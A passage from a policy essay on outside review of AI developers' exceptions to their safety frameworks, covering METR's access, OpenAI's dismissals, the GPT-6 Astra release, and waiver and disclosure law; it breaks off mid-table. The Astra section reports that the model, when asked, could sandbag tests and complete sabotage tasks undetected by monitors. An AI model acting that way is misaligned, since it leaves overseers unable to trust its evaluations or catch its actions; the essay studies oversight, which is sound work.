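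Shared beliefs, like friendships, could compromise a reviewer's independence. People who have spent years on AI risk may be stricter than most about a missing safeguard. But they may also readily accept that a careful developer should stay among the leaders, and the marginal-risk argument, which a reviewer of exceptions has to test, relies on that premise. METR would do well to include someone who doubts it in such a review.

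Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given them. Anthropic's power to do so undermines its comparison with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, because a bank can't remove its examiners. On staffing, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs writes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

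Six people can still do useful work if they choose what to examine. Suppose staff switched off a filter 1,000 times in a year, ten of them without the required approval. A team that checked 100 of the 1,000 at random would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the developer chose the 100, the team might find none. Small teams have also found real faults quickly. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications. Certifying that no faults remain is much harder for such a team.

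Readers need some way to check METR. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged that, after Anthropic's redactions to the November report, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. A second evaluator with the same access could examine the hidden evidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusions, as the engineers did for the auditors in Gujarat. But secrets could also leak from each additional team. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

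### The dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer with good access still depends on employees to say where to look. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR.

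Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to it for her work and the IT department had failed to revoke that access.

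OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three fired employees had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of them had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling was not limited to work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had written to its safety leadership, including continued work with outside researchers.

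Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about information and also be an unwelcome critic. OpenAI has an ordinary reason for keeping personnel matters private, although Balesni invited it to send the three any specific concerns in writing. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from METR. It has not done so so far, and six weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR.

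Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee deciding what to tell an assessor knows that METR's main contact lost his job and says he never learned what he had done wrong, so saying less is safer. The reviewer then loses sources like Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who warned his managers about the shuttle's seals, and may never find out that there was anything to ask about.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators but has no such condition for staff who talk to evaluators. A developer could fill much of this gap by stating in writing what employees may share. Anthropic has partly done this by telling its staff that they can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for information in the excluded categories. METR has also proposed private interviews with staff.

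If a developer dismisses someone who has recently spoken to a reviewer, it could show the reviewer its evidence for the dismissal in confidence. The reviewer already handles the company's secrets, so this would reveal little more, and the company could clear itself of retaliation without discussing an employee in public. But a reviewer that depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to contradict it, so someone else, such as a labour arbitrator, might be better suited to judge the evidence.

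### Which organisations could do the work

No existing kind of organisation has the skill, independence and capacity to review every part of an exception:

| Reviewer | Skill | Independence | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit and consulting firms | Good at tracing decisions through records, with fewer specialists in AI risk | Usually paid by the developer, and may sell it other services | Large, and can add staff quickly |
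| Evaluation nonprofits | Strong at testing models and finding gaps in risk arguments | Can refuse developers' money but need their permission to enter | Small teams |
| State institutes | Strong at testing, and may have access to secret intelligence | No fee from the developer, but subject to the government's priorities | Set by public budgets |
| Mixed panel | Broad, but relies on others for tests | Depends on who appoints it | A few important cases a year |

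Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models, and neither needs fees from developers. A state institute has some claim to speak for the public. But a government that wants its AI companies to grow may not want an institute to hold one back. The American centre is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business, and the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Developers might also reasonably worry that officials would delay their models for political reasons.

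The work of a review can be divided to suit these strengths. An audit firm could establish which safeguards were off, when, and who approved it. This work relies largely on records, so another firm could repeat a sample of it, which makes the first firm's commercial ties less dangerous. A nonprofit or a state institute could test the technical claims. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, and dividing the work would also keep reviews from depending entirely on METR.

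### Who is competent to judge an ethical reason

None of these organisations hires staff for their moral judgement, and knowing how to measure a risk doesn't give an evaluator special insight into whether strangers should have to bear it. But some of the ethical work takes skill, such as applying tests like Gert's and Bok's to the developer's reasons. Judges, lawyers and philosophers are more likely than engineers to have practice in this kind of argument.

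Training in ethics doesn't make a person's verdicts reliable. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements at least as much as everyone else's. So philosophers are more useful on a panel for testing the developer's argument than for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

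Panels of insiders and outsiders have long reviewed research on human subjects. Under American federal rules, a committee that approves such research must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may give information but not take part in the review. However, the rules allow four members of a five-person committee to work for the institution whose research they approve. A panel reviewing AI developers' exceptions would need to take evidence from the developer's staff but give them no vote.

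A panel of seven reviewing the request to help network defenders might consist of two technical evaluators, a lawyer, a philosopher, someone who runs a hospital's computer systems, and two members of the public chosen by lot. The evaluators would explain how much the wider exemption increases protection and risk. The hospital systems manager could describe what a month without protection would mean, and the members of the public might ask why people who will never use the model should share the risk.

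However varied their backgrounds, if the developer had appointed those seven people, their approval would only be advice, and the developer could dismiss them after their first refusal. They could decide on behalf of the people at risk only if a public body had appointed them and given them that power.

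## When review happens and what it can stop

How much a review can prevent depends on when it happens and what the reviewer is allowed to do. Even a panel appointed by a public body can do little if it first hears of an exception after the release, or if it can only write to the developer.

### Timing and powers

A reviewer can examine an exception before the developer decides on it, during the decision, while the exception is in use, or afterwards. The reviewer may have the power to advise the developer, publish findings, or delay or forbid a release.

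The timing of review matters most when the developer cannot take the release back. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but once it publishes the weights, copies stay in circulation. Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.01 percent chance each day of helping someone cause a disaster, or about 3.6 percent over a year. If a reviewer orders a hosted model shut down on day 30, the total risk is about 0.3 percent. If the weights are already public, the same order leaves the risk over the year close to 3.6 percent.

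Advice before a release helps a developer correct an honest mistake, but it does not stop a developer that is determined to release the model. Publishing the advice adds pressure, because customers, staff and legislators learn of the objection while the developer can still change its decision. A developer can escape that pressure if it is free to release the model the day before the report comes out, so reviewers with a right to publish before release also need the power to delay the release, at least briefly.

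A reviewer who can delay a release for 30 days has time to obtain missing tests, but a developer willing to wait can still release on day 31 unless the reviewer also has the power to forbid it. A reviewer who works alongside the developer may notice a missing safeguard in the second week of training, when it is easy to add. If that reviewer has no power to delay, they can only observe and report the problem.

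None of the four powers can undo an irreversible release. Criticism or a ban can still affect the next release, which helps when a developer repeatedly makes the same kind of exception, but not if the first exception leads to an epidemic.

The effect of a review also depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a release has to wait for approval, a busy reviewer holds it up, but if it goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, a busy or badly informed reviewer lets it through.

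### Approval and comment at Anthropic

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in it, so either can block the report by doing nothing. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer normally interprets the policy and is one of the two people whose decision may need approval, so the officer could also decide whether approval is needed.

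The rule also applies to reports, not directly to releases. Risk Reports come out months apart and cover the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released between two reports could be available for months before the board and the Trust vote on the report that covers it. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the approval rule mentions only Risk Reports. On a stricter reading, Anthropic may not act on the marginal-risk argument at all until the board and the Trust have approved a report, and adding one sentence to the policy would settle which reading is correct.

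Outside reviewers get involved even later. When Anthropic holds an external review, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish comments within 30 days of receiving it. Suppose Anthropic releases a model on March 1 and submits a report covering that model on April 20. The reviewers may get the report on April 27 and publish their comments on May 27, which is 87 days after the release and up to 37 days after the board and the Trust could have approved the report.

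Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. Finishing it by then would give directors and trustees a second opinion while they can still use it. The reviewers could still only publish their findings, though the policy lets them criticise Anthropic's conduct as well as its report if they keep its confidential information private.

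The yearly compliance reviewer has less influence, because the policy does not commit the developer to publish that review or wait for its result. If an exception begins at a random time, the next yearly review will be six months away on average, and the exception may be over by then. Homewood and colleagues discuss reviews triggered by events, but recommend yearly reviews even in their most demanding approach. Yearly reviews make sense for a framework as a whole, but a trigger works better for exceptions, since the developer knows when it is making one. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that a company could delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, which would give a compliance review some influence over those actions.

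### What OpenAI's committee can halt

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group examines releases in advance but can only advise. OpenAI states in its framework that the Group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand information, but the framework gives the full board the power to reverse a decision.

The committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI gave undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. These allow the committee to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee remains part of the non-profit foundation. Its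 chair, then the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of the board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

The committee can therefore forbid a release even if it complies with the framework. If OpenAI took this power away, it would have to answer to two state officials, but it can amend its framework by itself. A release does not need the committee's approval, so the committee has to learn of a problem and act before the release goes ahead. The undertakings mention halting releases, but a model at the Critical level can be dangerous during development. The committee's general power to require safety measures may also cover development, though the terms do not say so explicitly.

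The public can't tell how the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The attorneys general do not approve individual releases.

The existing bodies have these powers:

| | Before the decision | During it | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; outside testers | Outside testers | Anthropic's yearly compliance reviewer |
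| Publish | No standing arrangement | METR at Anthropic; METR and Apollo at OpenAI | External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Delay | OpenAI's committee | OpenAI's committee | OpenAI's board, for models it can still withdraw |
| Forbid | OpenAI's committee and board; Anthropic's board and Trust in marginal-risk cases | OpenAI's committee and board | OpenAI's board, for models it can still withdraw |

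No outside reviewer appears in the bottom two rows. Outsiders can advise and publish, but none of them can hold up a release.

### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. Its framework requires safeguards during development and a halt at the Critical level, but the halt can end as soon as OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

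The framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote in the document that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. Staff therefore had to work out the standard Astra had to meet while the model was on hold.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On August 18, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The largest planned training run and many other tasks involving Astra were still on hold, but some of Astra's training and testing had continued under the new controls.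 OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. It classified Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient on September 1, then released the model on September 3.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on when the duty began. If it began with the formal rating on September 1, OpenAI could say it had specified its safeguards by then and had nothing left to halt. If it began on August 7, continued training was allowed only if OpenAI had already defined the Critical standard. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out, and applying the same caution here would mean using the earlier date. On August 18 it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the previous weeks, so the standard may not have been complete on August 7. A compliance reviewer could settle this with a dated copy of the standard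 and the training logs, but OpenAI's announcements include neither.

OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough. Its announcements of August 7 and 18 and September 1 and 3 mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee, so outsiders cannot tell what either did. OpenAI had said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. It did not say that they would judge its safeguards or that the release depended on their agreement, and the framework did not require it to get anyone's agreement.

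The public had two days to object between the Critical rating and the release. On September 1 OpenAI published some test results, including a set of jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not publish the full safety report until launch day.

OpenAI first reported on launch day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI was relying on such monitors as a second layer of protection. This does not prove that the release was wrong, because the researchers had asked for evasion, and in other tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. But a reviewer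 who had seen the finding two weeks earlier could have asked whether the remaining safeguards were enough if the monitoring failed, while the answer could still affect the launch.

An outsider reviewing a release in advance also needs a finished argument to examine. In late September OpenAI proposed guidelines for writing safety cases during training, but described them as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines did not cover internal use or release. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, so it may now have something to show a reviewer before it decides on a release.

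OpenAI made the Astra decision easier to reverse by initially giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. It took a similar approach in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a second model rated Critical. CNA reports that OpenAI released it to a small group of vetted customers and planned to admit everyone approved for that level of access over the following weeks. Each time OpenAI widens access, it makes a new decision, which an outside reviewer could delay without taking the model away from people who already rely on it.

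### The American pause on virus research

In virology, officials have faced the same choice between a general halt and urgent exceptions. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes so that researchers can learn how it might become more dangerous. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

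When the pause ended in December 2017, The New York Times reported that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Exempting almost half does not by itself show that the agency was lax, because MERS was killing people at the time and researchers needed animals that could catch the disease to test treatments.

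The more serious weakness was that the NIH was judging work it had already chosen to fund. It was more detached than the laboratories but still had a stake in the projects. A developer's board is in a similar position, because it did not build the model but approved the strategy that depends on it.

A project could also avoid the pause by falling outside its definition, as the NIH decided in 2016 about bat coronavirus experiments planned by EcoHealth Alliance, a research non-profit. The NIH required the group to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said the group had broken its terms by not immediately reporting an unexpected result, which the group disputed. Such a condition is much weaker if the only people watching for the result are those who would have to stop work.

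The Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with review before funding. If an agency wanted to fund a study likely to create a dangerous enhanced virus, it had to refer the study to a group of federal experts. The group considered, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risks. The group then advised the agency, which decided whether to fund the study.

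The new group was a weaker check than the pause, but it reviewed projects before the agency had committed any money. Its main limitation was that the agencies decided which projects to refer to it, and they referred only about three in the first five years. The department also did not announce that two influenza projects had passed review in 2018, and the public learned of it from the journal *Science* the following year. An outside reviewer of AI developers would have the same limitation if each developer decided which exceptions to send it.

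### When approval would take too long

A developer facing an emergency can object that outside approval would come too late. In the earlier case, a model explains how to make a toxic gas when users type a certain phrase. Suppose each day without a repair adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and releasing the repair untested adds a one-time 0.5 points. Waiting more than five days for approval then adds more risk than the review could remove, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

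Slow reviewers are open to this objection, but a reviewer who is on duty can make some decisions very quickly. OpenAI already expects its own staff to pause an activity when its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Judging an exception is harder than judging an alarm, but an embedded evaluator who already knows the model could probably assess a narrow repair within a day or two.

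Many decisions are also less urgent than they seem just before the deadline. The 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the release would have been enough for a two-week outside review. A developer that plans an exception for a month but tells the reviewer only the day before has created the urgency itself.

Delay can also do harm when there is no emergency. According to CNA, OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, and that the model helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A month's delay might have left defenders unaware of those flaws for another month. But an attacker with access to the model could also have found them. Giving vetted defenders access first, as OpenAI did, limits both dangers.

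### Exceptions that lapse unless confirmed

In an emergency, a developer could act first under a provisional exception, which ends unless an outside reviewer confirms it by a deadline. American medical rules similarly let a doctor use an experimental treatment without a review committee's approval if a patient's life is in danger and there is no time to get it. The doctor must report the use to the committee within five working days, and any later use at the same institution needs the committee's review.

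In the toxic gas case, the company could release its repair on Monday, send the reviewer its evidence the same day, and lose the exception the following Monday unless the reviewer confirms it. The company would have to say at the start what would happen if the exception lapsed. Restoring the old version would bring back the flaw, so the company might limit the model to hospitals until testing is complete. If the company has no tolerable fallback, the reviewer cannot realistically refuse to confirm the exception.

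A provisional exception works only for steps the developer can reverse, such as giving named analysts access for 30 days. It does not work for publishing a model's weights, because copies will remain after the exception lapses. Before taking an irreversible step, the developer has to wait for approval or rely on a narrow clause that someone with public authority approved in advance.

Even a reversible exception can become permanent through repeated renewal. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Every president since 1979 has renewed the emergency declared over Iran that year. An expiry date does little to limit an exception when the person who wants the exception can renew it, as NASA's repeated launch waivers also showed.

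Exceptions can still last for years or become permanent when someone else decides whether to extend them. The French government needs parliament's approval to extend a state of emergency beyond 12 days. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times, for almost two years in all, and then put some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

Small risks add up over repeated renewals, as they do over releases. A reviewer who considers one month at a time may approve a 1 percent risk twelve times, for a total risk of about 11.4 percent over the year. The reviewer should therefore judge the whole period from the start of the exception to the end of the requested renewal.

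The medical rule requires ordinary review the second time an emergency exception is needed. But the US Food and Drug Administration accepts that a doctor should not deny a second patient emergency treatment just because the committee has not had time to meet. A rule for AI developers can be stricter, because they have more control over their timetable than doctors do and can start preparing for the next emergency as soon as the first ends.

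Such a rule might allow one renewal, and only if the developer presents evidence that it did not have the first time. A new exception to the same safeguard would count as a renewal, so the developer could not get more time by renaming the model. After 60 days, the developer would have to restore the safeguard or openly amend the commitment and defend the amendment before a reviewer. If it can't restore the safeguard by then, either the commitment was unrealistic or the developer was badly prepared, and another emergency exception would not fix either problem.

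If the reviewer has not answered by the deadline, the exception should still lapse. Otherwise a developer could send a six-person review team more requests than it can read and wait for the time to run out. Letting exceptions lapse this way would sometimes punish an honest developer for the reviewer's delay. To make this less common, the reviewer could have one short extension if it asks for specific missing evidence, and it would have to publish how often it missed its deadlines.

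## What the law asks of a developer that departs from its framework

Developers could accept deadlines like these voluntarily, but no law yet imposes them. Several laws make a developer's own framework binding but provide no procedure for exceptions. American securities law takes almost the opposite approach to corporate ethics codes. It lets companies waive their own rules but requires them to disclose the waivers to investors.

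### Enron and the disclosure of waivers

The Texas energy company Enron had an ethics code that restricted its officers from profiting from businesses that dealt with it. In 1999 its directors set the code aside so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that bought assets from Enron. They required two other senior officers to approve each deal and board committees to review the deals every year. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A board committee that investigated later found that these controls had failed and that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships.

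A compliance reviewer might have approved this waiver at the time, because the directors granted it in advance and attached safeguards. Investors had little chance to object because, according to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*, the media reported the details only after the fact. The New York Stock Exchange proposed reforms, which Congress adapted in Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

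The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rules, which cover waivers for a company's chief executive, finance chief and chief accountant. According to Best, Carlson and colleagues' *Disclosure of Codes of Ethics for Senior Officers*, the company must disclose the nature of the waiver and who received it. This includes implicit waivers, which occur when a company learns of a serious departure from its code and does not act within a reasonable time. Since 2004, companies have had four business days to disclose a waiver, the general limit for urgent company news described in Cooley's *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules*. They can do so on their own website instead of in an official filing (SEC, 2018).

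The SEC does not say who must approve a waiver or require the company to give reasons. But the New York Stock Exchange requires the board or a board committee to approve any waiver for a director or executive officer. Nasdaq requires the board to approve such a waiver and the company to give its reasons. Neither exchange requires approval from anyone outside the company.

In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller tested whether companies obey Section 406. They found that 200 randomly chosen companies had disclosed just one waiver under it in five years. Because waivers might simply be rare, they compared these disclosures with the business deals that a separate rule makes companies report with their own officers and directors. Ethics codes usually restrict such deals. Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers Under SOX* (2010) reprints an early abstract, covering four years,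 that mentions 30 apparent problems. If all 30 were undisclosed waivers, the companies had disclosed only about 3 percent of their waivers. Some were probably not waivers, but Rodrigues and Stegemoller conclude that companies evade Section 406 through "mistake, manipulation, or indifference".

A company can also word its code so that it never needs a waiver. If the code forbids officers to do business with the company, any such deal needs a waiver. But if the code adds "unless the audit committee approves", a deal the committee approves complies with the code, and the company has no waiver to disclose. Rodrigues, in *From Loyalty to Conflict*, warns that Section 406 may encourage companies to weaken their codes in order to avoid disclosing waivers. Langevoort (2010), in *Placebo Statutes?*, finds that research offers two explanations for the failure, that companies' lawyers did not follow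 the rules and that the SEC wrote poor ones. Better enforcement would help get lawyers to follow the rules but would not stop a company from weakening its code.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller suggest replacing the disclosure of waivers with immediate disclosure of top officers' deals with the company, regardless of what the company's code says. Legislators could similarly require an AI developer to report every release made while a known way of breaking its weapons filter remained unfixed. The developer could not then avoid reporting a release by claiming it wasn't an exception. But legislators would have to decide in advance which facts developers must report, and their list could soon be out of date.

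### California makes frameworks binding

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

Different kinds of departure have different legal consequences under this rule. A developer that uses an exception clause in its framework complies with the law if it meets the clause's conditions. If it grants itself a waiver that the framework does not allow, it breaks the law, and the main provision contains no defence for emergencies or good intentions. If it reinterprets a commitment, the outcome depends on whether a court accepts its reading.

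The easiest way for a developer to depart from its framework is to amend it. After a "material modification", the developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the law does not define the term. The developer can also rely on the change before publishing it. For example, it could drop a test on June 1, release a model on June 2 and publish the new text and justification on July 1. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since it requires the company to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect.

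When a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, of outside evaluators' involvement, and of the other steps it took to fulfil its framework, but it does not have to announce an exception. If it skipped a test and described the remaining steps as though they were all its framework required, it could be breaking a separate ban on misleading statements about its compliance. That ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a company that reasonably misreads its framework may escape liability for claiming to have complied and still be liable for failing to comply.

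Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Even the smallest developer covered by the law earns that much in about 18 hours. If a waiver lets a developer release a model a week earlier, the fine may cost less than the delay would have. The company also pays the fine, whereas in Obstfeld's model of escape clauses, the penalty falls on the person who decides. The publicity from a lawsuit might deter developers more than the fine, but the attorney general would first have to learn of the exception. As of early December 2026, no penalty for breaking a framework appears to have been made public, despite the Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI.

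### New York and Illinois go further

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of it matches California's law, but it requires a framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail". The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it. The office may consider further reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. Without a new statute, it could perhaps require developers to report each exception within four business days, as companies must for ethics waivers.

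Illinois requires developers to comply with their own frameworks from January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law, SB 315, as the first in America to require outside audits of large AI developers. Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor must report each year whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviation and give its rationale. Because the law requires compliance with the framework, an unauthorised waiver would count as a deviation if it was material.

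This law comes closer than the other state laws to requiring reasons for an exception. The auditor must record the rationale and recommend improvements to the developer's procedures, but does not have to say whether the rationale was good enough. The report may also arrive long after the exception. Suppose a developer waives a test in January 2028 and its auditor delivers a report on that year in February 2029. The developer then has another 30 days to publish a redacted version, so the public may wait about 14 months.

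The law prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The law gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and everything else reasonably necessary, but does not provide for a second auditor to repeat any of the work.

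Employees can help expose an exception that the auditor misses. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed protects certain safety staff who report a violation to the attorney general, a state or federal agency, or a suitable person inside the company. Outside evaluators and auditors are not on this list, so an engineer who reported an improper waiver only to METR would not be protected under this provision. This version also sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for breaking the framework or failing to commission an audit.

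New York and Illinois also limit one form of the marginal-risk argument. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The developer could still argue that its model did not materially contribute to the harm.

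### California's voluntary verifiers

In September 2026 California passed two further laws on outside review. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Under SB 813, a state agency will select and regulate independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028 to take the required steps. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says developers can choose whether to use these organisations.

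An early draft would have given developers a reason to take part. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The certifying organisation would also have had to withdraw certification from a model that no longer met its requirements, so a developer that made an exception would have risked losing this legal protection.

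Such a presumption could also have protected careless developers if their certifiers were lenient. The legislature's summary of the final bill mentions neither the presumption nor the duty to withdraw certification. The law may therefore give California better reviewers, but it does not require developers to disclose exceptions to them.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that does not follow the code must show compliance another way.

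Under the code's safety chapter, a company sends its framework to the EU's AI Office and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also gives the Office a report on the model with detailed reasons for that judgement. If it changes the framework, it has to record how and why.

The code deals with exceptions more directly than the American state laws do. At least once a year, a company with a model on the market must assess whether it has followed its framework. The assessment must include any "non-adherence" and the reasons for it. Non-adherence could cover a waiver or a plain breach, though a company that has reinterpreted its framework may again decide that it has nothing to list. The public may never see the reasons, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to deal with the risks.

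The code also generally requires a company to have independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The evaluators provide evidence but do not decide whether the model is released.

Europe's penalties are much larger than those in the American states. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before making an exception, and these powers affect a bad one only if the Commission finds out and acts.

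### When a broken promise counts as deception

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it as law, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Signing a safety commitment may have legal consequences, because a company can deceive people by breaking a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something important to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

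Deception law is better at exposing hidden exceptions than at preventing unjustified ones. Suppose a developer advertises that it releases a model only after outside testers have tried and failed to break its filter. If a hospital buys the model because of that claim, and the developer has secretly waived the test, the FTC would have a good case. The case would be much weaker if the developer had clearly announced the waiver before the sale, even if the waiver was reckless.

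It also works poorly for people who never relied on the promise. Someone who falls ill in an epidemic may never have heard of the developer, let alone read its framework. The FTC could act on behalf of misled customers, but those customers might only have been harmed by buying a less safe product than they expected.

Vague promises are harder to enforce. A developer that promises "appropriate" testing can argue that a reasonable customer would not expect any particular test, and that it always described its framework as a living document. Still, amending a promise does not always remove liability. In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it out and changed its privacy policy. The FTC objected both to the broken promise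 and to applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from renting out the information. A developer that changed its safety terms for customers with existing contracts could face a similar objection, although it is less clear whether the objection would apply to a model they have not yet bought.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. A developer under an order about its safety commitments could therefore face much larger penalties for a second broken promise than for the first.

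Reuters reported on September 30, 2026, that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An inquiry is not a finding of deception and may end without charges.

### The rules compared

| Rule | May a company depart from its own rules? | Must it disclose this and give reasons? | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
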